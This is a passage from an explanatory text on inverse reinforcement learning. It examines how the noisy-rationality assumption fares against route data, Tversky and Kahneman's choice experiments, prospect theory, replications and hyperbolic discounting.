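The data came from the GPS devices of 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to learn the weights of 22 features, then tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

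| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin rule | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise in each action, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noise over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Both noisy models beat the margin rule, and the differences between the route-level model and the others were statistically significant. But the improvement is modest, since assuming that drivers take the fastest route gets 72% of the distance right. The drivers were also experienced and on familiar roads, so one would expect them to choose well. Ziebart and colleagues discarded some trips, including those that were too noisy or went round in circles, and to save computation they trained the model by comparison with a limited set of reasonably good routes. The experiment shows that noisy rationality predicts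 competent behaviour well, but they had no independent measure of what the drivers cared about, so they could not check whether the weights matched it.

### Where the exponential formula comes from

Many formulas assign higher probability to better actions, so the choice of an exponential one needs a justification. Ziebart and colleagues justified it with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Under the principle, an observer should choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, because choosing any other would mean assuming something without evidence.

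Suppose the student has three routes to lunch, which take 4, 5 and 6 minutes, and we know only that his walks average 4.4 minutes. He might take the 4-minute route 80% of the time and the 6-minute route the rest, or split his walks 60–40 between the two shorter routes. Both patterns match the average, but each rules out a route without evidence. The distribution with the highest entropy gives the three routes probabilities of 68%, 24% and 8%. The formula is exponential because each extra minute multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.35.

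The general derivation is short. We want the probabilities P that maximise −Σ P log P, on the condition that they add up to 1 and that the average of the features, Σ P f, equals the observed average. The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each condition, μ to the first and θ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each P to zero gives

−log P − 1 + μ + θ·f = 0

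so P is proportional to exp(θ·f). The multipliers θ, which began as a device for enforcing the averages, turn out to be the reward weights. In the example, θ is log 0.35, or about −1.1, so the observer concludes that a minute's walk costs the student 1.1 points.

This argument is about what an observer should assume when he knows only some averages, and it does not depend on how people make decisions. Its conclusion varies with which features the observer measures and which routes he counts.

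Economists reached the same formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. In the discrete choice models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each option has a value Q that the observer can model, plus a shock ε that only the person choosing knows. For example, the student might want to avoid a colleague who is queuing at the Korean truck today. He rationally takes the option with the highest Q + ε, but his choices look random to anyone who can't see the shocks. John Rust extended these models to sequences of decisions in 1987. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show how closely the extended models match maximum-entropy IRL.

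The shocks have to follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. In its basic form, the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose the shock to option 1 is x. The student picks option 1 if the shock to every other option j is less than x + Q₁ − Qⱼ. If the shocks are independent, we can multiply the probabilities of these events and average over all the values that x could take:

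P(1) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(Qⱼ − Q₁)

The sum S includes option 1 itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(Q₁) gives exp(Q₁) / Σ exp(Qⱼ), which is noisy rationality with β = 1. If the shocks are σ times as large, β becomes 1/σ.

Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive. Economists use it largely because it gives a simple formula, whereas normally distributed shocks require a lot of computation. The assumption that shocks are independent is also restrictive and causes problems when two options are similar.

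The two derivations and Bayesian IRL give much the same probabilities, but the randomness means something different in each. In Bayesian IRL it is error, in discrete choice models it is good reasons that the observer can't see, and in the maximum-entropy argument it is the observer's own uncertainty. When a student who usually eats Korean food turns east one day, we can't tell from the formula whether he made a mistake or had a reason. This hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's lunch, but it matters a great deal for a machine meant to help him, because the machine should correct a mistake and respect a reason.

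### Choices between two answers

With only two options, the noisy-rationality formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. The student's first step, with its 73% chance of going west, was a choice of this kind.

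The same formula is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score answers so that the recorded preferences are as probable as possible under the formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Christiano and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots and video games in 2017. They wanted a way to train machines on tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a reward function.

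The gap between two answers' scores depends on how much raters disagree. If 73% of raters prefer answer A, the scores are 1 apart, and if 90% do, they are 2.2 apart. If all of them prefer A, the data put no upper limit on the gap. A developer who trains a reward model this way is doing a simple form of IRL, with raters' judgements as the behaviour. The developer is assuming that raters err at random, and less often when the difference in quality is large.

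Noisy rationality is also still the usual assumption for longer sequences of behaviour. Rawat and Rust say the framework that produces these probabilities is now prevalent in IRL, and they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people. The largest published application they know of used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of route suggestions by 16–24%.

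### The case for noisy rationality

Training a machine to copy what people do avoids assumptions about rationality, but copied behaviour does not carry over to new situations as well as inferred desires do. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour shows little directly about how drivers would respond to a lower tax. Economists used a discrete choice model to infer what Danish drivers wanted from their cars, then calculated how they would respond to tax changes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Predictions of this kind require some assumption about how goals lead to actions, and the argument for noisy rationality is that it is a reasonable one to start from.

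The noisily rational model is also easy to compute with. In Ziebart and colleagues' version, when the outcome of every action is certain, an algorithm that improves the weights step by step will not get stuck before it reaches the best ones. It adjusts the weights according to the difference between the features of the routes people took and those of the routes the model predicts. When the two match, the machine earns the same reward as the people it learned from, whatever their true weights are, provided that they care only about the features in the model. The machine can therefore do as well as those people even if it misjudges what they want, but it is not guaranteed to do better and may repeat their mistakes.

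Noisy rationality also allows for errors that a strict model cannot explain. A wrong turn lowers the probability of the true reward function without ruling it out, and the student's other walks can raise that probability again.

Noise in people's choices also lets an observer infer how strongly they prefer one thing to another. If two students always walk west, an observer using a strict model can't distinguish the one who loves Korean food from the one who slightly prefers it. Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the difference in their values. At β = 1, a student who steps west 73% of the time values that step 1 point more than the alternative, and one who does so 95% of the time values it 3 points more. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) makes a related point about the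 constant reward function. This function can explain any optimal behaviour, but it can't explain every behaviour under maximum entropy, because an actor with nothing to gain would have no reason to favour one route.

Some ambiguity about the rewards remains. Suppose we add 3 points whenever the student steps onto square 4 and take away 3 whenever he steps off it. Any walk from square 5 to either truck still earns the same total, so the bonus wouldn't change his behaviour. But if a truck then parked on square 4, an observer who believed in the bonus would expect the student to stop there and keep the 3 points. Rawat and Rust describe the same danger for a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city traffic and then has to drive in the country. One remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two are enough to determine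 the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

A good fit to past choices is not evidence that someone is noisily rational, because the formula is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The resulting model fits the observed behaviour perfectly. If the student gives in to the smell of the Korean grill nine days out of ten, the model fits his lunches exactly by representing this as a preference for Korean food. Support for the assumption has to come from predictions about new situations, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiments show that it fails in some of them.

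### The duplicate route

The formula also makes strange predictions when some options are nearly identical. Suppose two routes to lunch, left and right, are equally good, so the student takes each half the time. The university then lays a second path alongside the right-hand one, just as good and leading to the same place. The formula now gives each of the three equally good options a probability of 1/3, so the share of walks that go right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Changing β makes no difference because all the values are equal.

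Economists have known about this problem since at least 1960, when Gérard Debreu raised it against the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice model, from which the formula descends. Both derivations of the formula lead to the problem. The maximum-entropy argument spreads probability over the list of options, so listing the same route twice doubles its weight. The discrete choice argument gives each path an independent shock, but if the student avoids the right-hand path because the sun is in his eyes, he will avoid its neighbour too.

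Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that the problem is especially serious in robotics. A robot arm can move between two points in a continuous range of ways, so nearly every movement has others much like it, and some have many more than others. They tested the noisy-rationality formula with an online task in which each participant chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 people saw the same left-hand path and three similar ones on the right. The formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

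Bobu and colleagues propose a correction called LESS, which keeps the exponential formula but divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. Three identical paths then share the weight of one, so LESS predicts 47.5% for the left-hand path. The 41% they observed differed significantly from the standard formula's prediction but not from that of LESS. With only 37 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. The result is evidence against the standard formula, but it does not show that LESS is exactly right.

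The correction needs a measure of similarity, which somebody has to choose. Applying the noise to single actions, as Bayesian IRL does, doesn't solve this problem, because the probabilities then depend on where the routes divide, which may have little to do with how similar they are. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, which looks like a sensible way to treat near-duplicates. But it gives the same routes different probabilities on the way back from B to A, because the roads divide at different points in that direction.

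Crowding affects what a machine learns as well as what it predicts. Under the standard formula, a demonstrated movement is weaker evidence of the person's goal when it has many close neighbours than when it has few, because more good options compete with it. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, LESS inferred goals more accurately than the standard formula when the simulated people behaved as LESS assumes, and the standard formula did better when they behaved as it assumes.

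They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. A computer cannot consider every possible movement, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of movements. In the laptop task, LESS's inferences from single demonstrations were more consistent than the standard formula's when the samples contained 100 movements or fewer, but not when they were larger. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the standard formula was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' exact preferences, so the experiment could not show which model inferred them more accurately.

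## What Tversky and Kahneman found about real choices

In Bobu and colleagues' grid task, the noisy-rationality formula failed because some options were nearly identical. It also fails in choices between two clearly different options. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began collecting such choices in the 1970s, along with errors people make when they estimate probabilities.

### Errors in judging probability

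Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argue that people estimate probabilities with a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, which usually work well enough but sometimes lead to large and predictable errors. People using the representativeness heuristic judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much that person resembles its typical member. A shy, tidy man called Steve sounds like a librarian, so people think he probably is one, although there are many more farmers than librarians.

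In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants heard that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high when engineers are the majority, but participants gave nearly the same answers in both conditions. One sketch, of an able and popular man called Dick, contained no clue to his profession, so the right probability that he was an engineer was 70% or 30%, depending on what participants had heard. Participants gave those answers when they had no sketch, but after reading about Dick they said 50%.

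People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have *r* as their third letter than start with *r*, but most people think the opposite, because it is easier to recall words by their first letter. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people how many different committees they could form from a group of ten. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, since every committee of two leaves out a group of eight.

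People also start from whatever number is in front of them and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman call this anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The food-truck model assumes that the student reached his beliefs by Bayes' rule. If he didn't, an observer who knows exactly what the student has seen may still get his beliefs wrong, and then misread his desires.

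Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Maya Bar-Hillel that shows how this could happen. People could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. A significant majority bet on the seven draws, which have a 48% chance of success. Most people also preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which succeeds 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute these choices to people anchoring on the chance of success in a single draw.

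A noisily rational person who knows the odds takes the worse of two bets at most half the time, whatever β is. An observer who assumed that these people knew the odds would have to conclude that they wanted to lose, or that they preferred some ways of drawing marbles to others.

### Two choices that noisy rationality cannot fit

People might still choose rationally once they know the probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, tested this by stating the probabilities in the question. They asked people to choose between imaginary gambles for Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical Israeli family had an income of about 3,000 pounds a month. Seventy-two people answered each of these problems:

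| | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Problem 2 | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

Both majority choices seem sensible. In Problem 1, an extra 100 pounds hardly seems worth even a small risk of going home with nothing. In Problem 2, the player will probably get nothing anyway, and the two options give almost the same chance of winning, so he may as well try for the larger prize. But nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer the popular option in both problems.

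To see why, let u(x) be the utility of x pounds, and set u(0) to 0. In Problem 1, the certain 2,400 is better than the gamble by

u(2400) − [0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400)] = 0.34u(2400) − 0.33u(2500)

In Problem 2, the chance of 2,400 is better than the chance of 2,500 by

0.34u(2400) − 0.33u(2500)

The two differences are the same because Kahneman and Tversky made Problem 2 by taking a 66% chance of 2,400 away from both options in Problem 1. The economist Maurice Allais had published a similar puzzle in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky call the pattern of choices the certainty effect, because people give extra weight to an outcome that is certain.

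Write Δ for this difference. Under noisy rationality, the probability of choosing the 2,400 option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Since Δ is the same in both problems, so is P. This is true for every β and every utility function, however cautious or greedy the person is. It is also true on average for a group of people with different utility functions and different βs, because each person's probability is the same in both problems. The model therefore predicts equal percentages, but the actual ones were 65 points apart. With 72 answers to each problem, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 16 points only one time in twenty.

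The exponential formula isn't to blame. Any formula in which choices depend only on the difference in expected utility makes the same prediction.

Noisy rationality cannot explain percentages this far apart, even if β differs between the problems. It might differ, since a gamble with three outcomes is harder to assess than one with two. But someone with a positive Δ chooses the 2,400 option at least half the time in either problem, and everyone else chooses it at most half the time. To get 82% in Problem 1, at least 64% of the people must have a positive Δ, even if all of them always choose the certain money and everyone else chooses it half the time. In Problem 2, those 64% would choose the 2,400 option at least half the time, so its share could not fall below 32%, but it was 17%. By the same reasoning, the gap cannot exceed 50 points, however β varies.

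An observer who fitted the standard model to these answers would get the best fit by predicting about 49.5% in both problems. The observer would conclude that people are indifferent between the options or choose at random, although anyone who had seen the table could correctly guess more than four out of five answers.

Expected utility could still explain these choices if getting nothing feels worse to someone who has just turned down a certain 2,400 than to someone who took a long shot. The two "nothings" would then have different utilities, and the proof would not apply. But an observer who allows this has to work out a new utility for "nothing" for each set of options, and can no longer use what they learned from one choice to predict the next.

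Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe a version of the test that makes it harder to defend the assumption that people are rational. Without being told any probabilities, 156 money managers at a workshop chose between payments that depended on how much the Dow Jones share index would rise by the next day.

| | Rise below 30 points | Rise of 30 to 35 | Rise above 35 | Share who chose it |
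|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safer option | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Problem 1, riskier option | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem 2, safer option | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem 2, riskier option | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

The problems differ only in what both options pay if the index rises by less than 30 points. In that case, both options pay the same amount, so the manager has nothing to regret. Regret over the option not taken therefore can't explain why the managers' preferences changed.

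The same managers answered both problems, so we can also test the model by counting how many switched in each direction. If someone chooses the safer option with probability p each time, the chance that he switches from safer to riskier is p(1 − p), and so is the chance that he switches the other way, so the two kinds of switch should be about equally common. But 53% of the managers switched from safer to riskier, and the percentages in the table imply that only about 8% did the reverse. Tversky and Kahneman repeated the test with 98 Stanford students, using a football match, and paid one student in ten according to one of that student's choices. Of these students, 46% switched from safer to riskier and about 16% did the reverse.

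### Describing the same choice in different ways

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found that people also change their minds even when only the description of the options changes, which is known as a framing effect. In their best-known example, a disease is about to break out in the United States and will probably kill 600 people, and the government has to choose between two programmes.

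| Description | Certain option | Gamble | Share who chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die, so both groups had the same choice. Each option has the same expected utility in both groups, whatever value someone puts on a life, so noisy rationality again predicts equal percentages. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and doctors. Some people may have taken "200 live" to mean "at least 200", which would make the two certain options different.

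Another of their experiments is less open to this suspicion because it used sums of money and stated probabilities. Each group was given a different version of a game, and one participant in ten played for real money.

| Version of the game | Share who chose $30 |
|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 (77 people) | 78% |
| A 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45; players choose before the game starts (85 people) | 74% |
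| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 (81 people) | 42% |

In the two-stage game, a player who chooses the $30 has a 25% chance of getting it, and one who chooses the $45 has a chance of 25% × 80%, or 20%. The odds in the last row are the same, but 74% chose the $30 in the two-stage game and 42% chose it when given the choice in the last row. The $30 seems certain in the two-stage game, though the player will probably never reach the stage that offers it.

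The first and last rows together give another example of the certainty effect, but a less decisive one than the 2,400-pound problems. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so noisy rationality predicts that choices will move towards 50–50. It does not predict that a typical person's preference will reverse, though averages over a mixed group can change in more complicated ways.

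People may also prefer options that are worse by any standard. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to consider together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150 people, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while only 3% did the opposite.

Taken together, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular ones give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better however the gamble turns out. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. So the 73% had considered each decision on its own, although the instructions told them to look at both, rather than expressing an unusual taste. The researchers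 found a similar pattern when they used real money.

IRL usually describes a state by its facts, such as how many people live or how much money the actor has. The state could also include the wording of the question, with different rewards for "saved" and "not killed", but few people would accept that as an account of what they want. This leaves open whether people whose choices change with the wording have a settled preference for the observer to find.

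### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation is prospect theory. It keeps the idea that people add up the weighted values of the possible outcomes, but changes how those values and weights are calculated. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, has formulas for both.

People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, which is often what they have now. With the median estimates from 1992, the value of gaining or losing x dollars is

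v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is less than 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, so losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100 pleases.

The theory then replaces probabilities with decision weights, using the function

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, this turns a 1% chance into a weight of 5.5%, a 50% chance into 42% and a 99% chance into 91%. Small changes in probability therefore matter most near impossibility and near certainty. When a gamble has several possible gains, each one's weight is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better).

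We can use these formulas to value the gamble in Problem 1, which offers a 33% chance of 2,500 pounds, a 66% chance of 2,400 pounds and a 1% chance of nothing.

- The weight on 2,500 is w(0.33) = 0.334.
- The chance of getting at least 2,400 is 99%, so the weight on 2,400 is w(0.99) − w(0.33) = 0.577.
- The values are v(2,500) = 978 and v(2,400) = 943.
- The gamble is worth 0.334 × 978 + 0.577 × 943, or about 871.

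The certain 2,400 is worth 943, so the formulas predict that people will take it. By these formulas, the gamble is worth the same as about 2,190 pounds for certain, although it pays 2,409 on average. In Problem 2, the chance of 2,500 is worth 0.334 × 978 = 327, and the chance of 2,400 is worth w(0.34) × 943 = 320. The formulas therefore predict that people will choose the larger prize, and 83% did. Raising a probability from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005 to its weight, but raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.088.

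The estimates came from different people in a different country, so the predictions for these two choices could have been wrong. But Tversky and Kahneman already knew about the certainty effect when they chose the form of the weighting function.

They estimated the numbers from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, none of whom had special training in decision theory. In three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student gambles alongside a series of sure amounts. From the student's choices, the researchers worked out which sure amount the student valued as much as each gamble. The table compares some of the median amounts with what the formulas give.

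| Gamble | Average outcome | Median sure amount | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The students overvalued long shots and undervalued gains that were nearly certain. They would give up more than the average loss to avoid a small risk of losing, but they preferred to gamble when a loss was nearly certain. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

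The students' answers were also quite noisy. When they valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their answers was only 0.55 on average. A realistic model of these students would need to include both the biases and the noise. One way to build it is to replace expected utility in the exponential formula with prospect theory's values, as some IRL methods do.

### Replications and disputes

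In 2019, an international team gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums of money to local incomes. Overall, 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems came out as they had in 1979, whereas many other famous results in psychology have disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments. The comparison between the two 2,400-pound problems came out the same way in every country.

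Most effects were smaller than in 1979. Any real gap between the 2,400-pound problems contradicts the standard prediction of equal percentages. But the gap must exceed 50 points to rule out a β that varies between problems, and the evidence for a gap that large comes from the original 72 answers to each problem.

In the same replication, prospect theory could account for 91% of people's pairs of answers, and expected utility for only about 44%. This comparison favors prospect theory, because it allows three of the four possible pairs of answers while expected utility allows two. Random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time and expected utility 50%. Even so, people's actual answers fit expected utility less often than random answers would.

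The least reliable result was the reflection effect, in which people who avoid risks with gains seek them with losses. It was missing from the one comparison that failed. It was also largely absent from the Italian data in *How does decision-making change during challenging times?*, which were collected during periods of great uncertainty, when people generally preferred sure outcomes. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* found that fewer people avoided the risk in a problem about losses (56%) than in one about gains (84%), but most people avoided it in both.

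That replication had mixed results with other problems from 1981. People were still less willing to buy a theatre ticket after losing a ticket (77%) than after losing $10 in cash (90%). But the replication did not confirm that people will go further to save $5 on a $15 purchase (11%) than on a $125 one (7%), as the difference was not statistically significant.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected in the 1990s that many of the supposed errors in judging probability are not errors. On one view, a probability is how often something happens in a long series of cases, so there is no correct probability that a single person, such as Dick, is an engineer. Gigerenzer also argued that people reason better when they are asked about frequencies, such as how many out of 100. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people make systematic errors about frequencies too.

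One of their questions from 1974 supports this reply. A large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and each counts the days in a year on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Of 95 students, 53 thought the two hospitals would count about the same number of days, and only 21 correctly chose the small one, where the percentage varies more. The students were comparing numbers of days, so Gigerenzer's point about single cases doesn't apply. His objection also has little force against the paired gambles, which test whether people's choices are consistent and don't require anyone to estimate a probability.

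More recently, researchers have disputed why these patterns occur. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value gambles, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. This mirror is simply $2.50 described in a complicated way. People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the gambles, often to the same degree. They seemed to distort probabilities and to be averse to losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and they could not lose anything. People who made these errors with mirrors also tended to make them with gambles. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in handling complicated options.

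Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and argue that the similarity between gambles and mirrors was due to a confusing experiment. They found that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on questions checking whether they understood the task. These participants also chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Oprea replies that the other 25% also misvalued the mirrors on average, and that the median hides this because their errors are lopsided.

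The percentages in the 2,400-pound problems are equally far apart whichever side's explanation is right, so noisy rationality fails either way. The cause matters more to a machine that has to choose for someone. If people really dislike uncertainty, the machine should probably take the certain 2,400 pounds for them, but if they only had trouble with a hard calculation, it might do better to work out the gamble's value for them.

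### Predicting thousands of choices

Kahneman and Tversky picked their problems to expose departures from expected utility, so their results don't show how often noisy rationality fails in general. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) had people choose between the two gambles in each of 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many pairs as in the largest earlier dataset. Participants received money based on one of their choices. The researchers used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory, and tested it on pairs they had not used for training.

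| Theory | Pairs for which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| A mixture of simple strategies | 84.2% |
| A network with no theory built in | 84.8% |

Their expected-utility model is noisy rationality with a utility function learned from the data. It came within four points of the best model, and prospect theory improved on it by only one. Noisy rationality is therefore a decent guide to what most people will choose across a broad range of gambles. But this measure counts only whether a model predicts the more popular option, so a model can score well even if it is wrong about how popular that option is. The learned utility function also treated losses and gains differently, which means it included some of what Kahneman and Tversky would call bias. An IRL observer would interpret that bias as part of what the person wants.

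The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. Noisy rationality and prospect theory both calculate the value of each action separately, so replacing expected utility with prospect theory would not remove this source of error.

The mixture model learned two utility functions, only one of which gave extra weight to losses. Which one described people better depended mainly on the largest and smallest amounts at stake and on how much the outcomes varied. If this is right, no single number such as 2.25 describes loss aversion. Even in the 1992 experiment, the median estimates did not fit every answer. They imply that people would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win about $274, but the students' median answer was $202. Peterson and colleagues also found that people overweighted small probabilities much less than prospect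 theory usually assumes.

With as little data as earlier experiments had, theories designed by people predicted choices better than the neural networks. The networks predicted better only when they had more data. In *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson, Stuart Russell and colleagues had already combined the two by training networks on existing psychological models and then adjusting them with a small number of real decisions. This gave the best results up to then on two standard tests.

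Networks have since learned to predict choices whose outcome depends on another person. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. It predicted people's moves more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. This was possible only because people departed from those theories in regular ways.

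## The view that the model should include human biases and limited thinking

If people's mistakes follow regular patterns, an observer can build those patterns into the planner and still infer what people want from what they do. Some researchers add particular biases to the planner, such as impatience or a distorted sense of probability. Others assume that people would choose well if they could think for long enough, and attribute their mistakes to stopping too early.

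*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wants to quit. A noisily rational model would infer from the habit that this person prefers to smoke, and a machine that used the model to help them would supply cigarettes. The paper instead allows for false beliefs and for plans that people make and later abandon, which are both common departures from rational choice.

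### Preferences that change as the moment approaches

The discount factor γ from the lunch example multiplies a reward by the same number for every step of delay. Economists call this exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, which fits people's choices better, value falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

value = amount / (1 + kd)

Here d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 0.2 and we measure the delay in days.

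| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 91.7 |
| $100 in 5 days or $110 in 6 days | 50 | 50 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 14.3 | 15.3 |

A month ahead, this person plans to wait the extra day for the $110, but once the $100 is less than five days away, he decides to take the $100 instead.

Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because an extra 30 days multiplies both values by γ³⁰ and leaves their order unchanged. Adding noise doesn't produce it either, because a noisily rational person would still choose the option he values more at least half the time in both cases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

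What people do about a reversal depends on whether they see it coming. Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 point, exercising in the next step costs 16, and the benefit in the step after that is worth 30. Going home is worth nothing. If k is 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

After buying the membership, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he now prefers to go home. A naive actor doesn't foresee this, so he buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated actor realises that he wouldn't go, so he doesn't buy it. A resolute actor buys it and makes himself exercise as planned. All three have the same desires and the same impatience, but an observer who assumed exponential discounting would draw different conclusions about what each wants.

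### Inferring the temptation along with the preference

Evans and colleagues model naive and sophisticated actors who choose among restaurants on a small map. Both kinds choose noisily, with a probability that grows exponentially with this expected utility:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the immediate utility of the action, and the average covers the states s′ that might follow and the actions a′ that the actor expects to take there. The naive actor predicts those later actions using a delay of d + 1, in effect assuming that his future self will see the options as he does now. The sophisticated actor resets the delay to 0 when predicting them, because by then the nearest rewards will be immediate.

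In their main example, Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same donut shop was closer to where she started, so her walk makes little sense if she wanted donuts all along. Going into the donut shop also makes little sense if she wanted the café and was rational.

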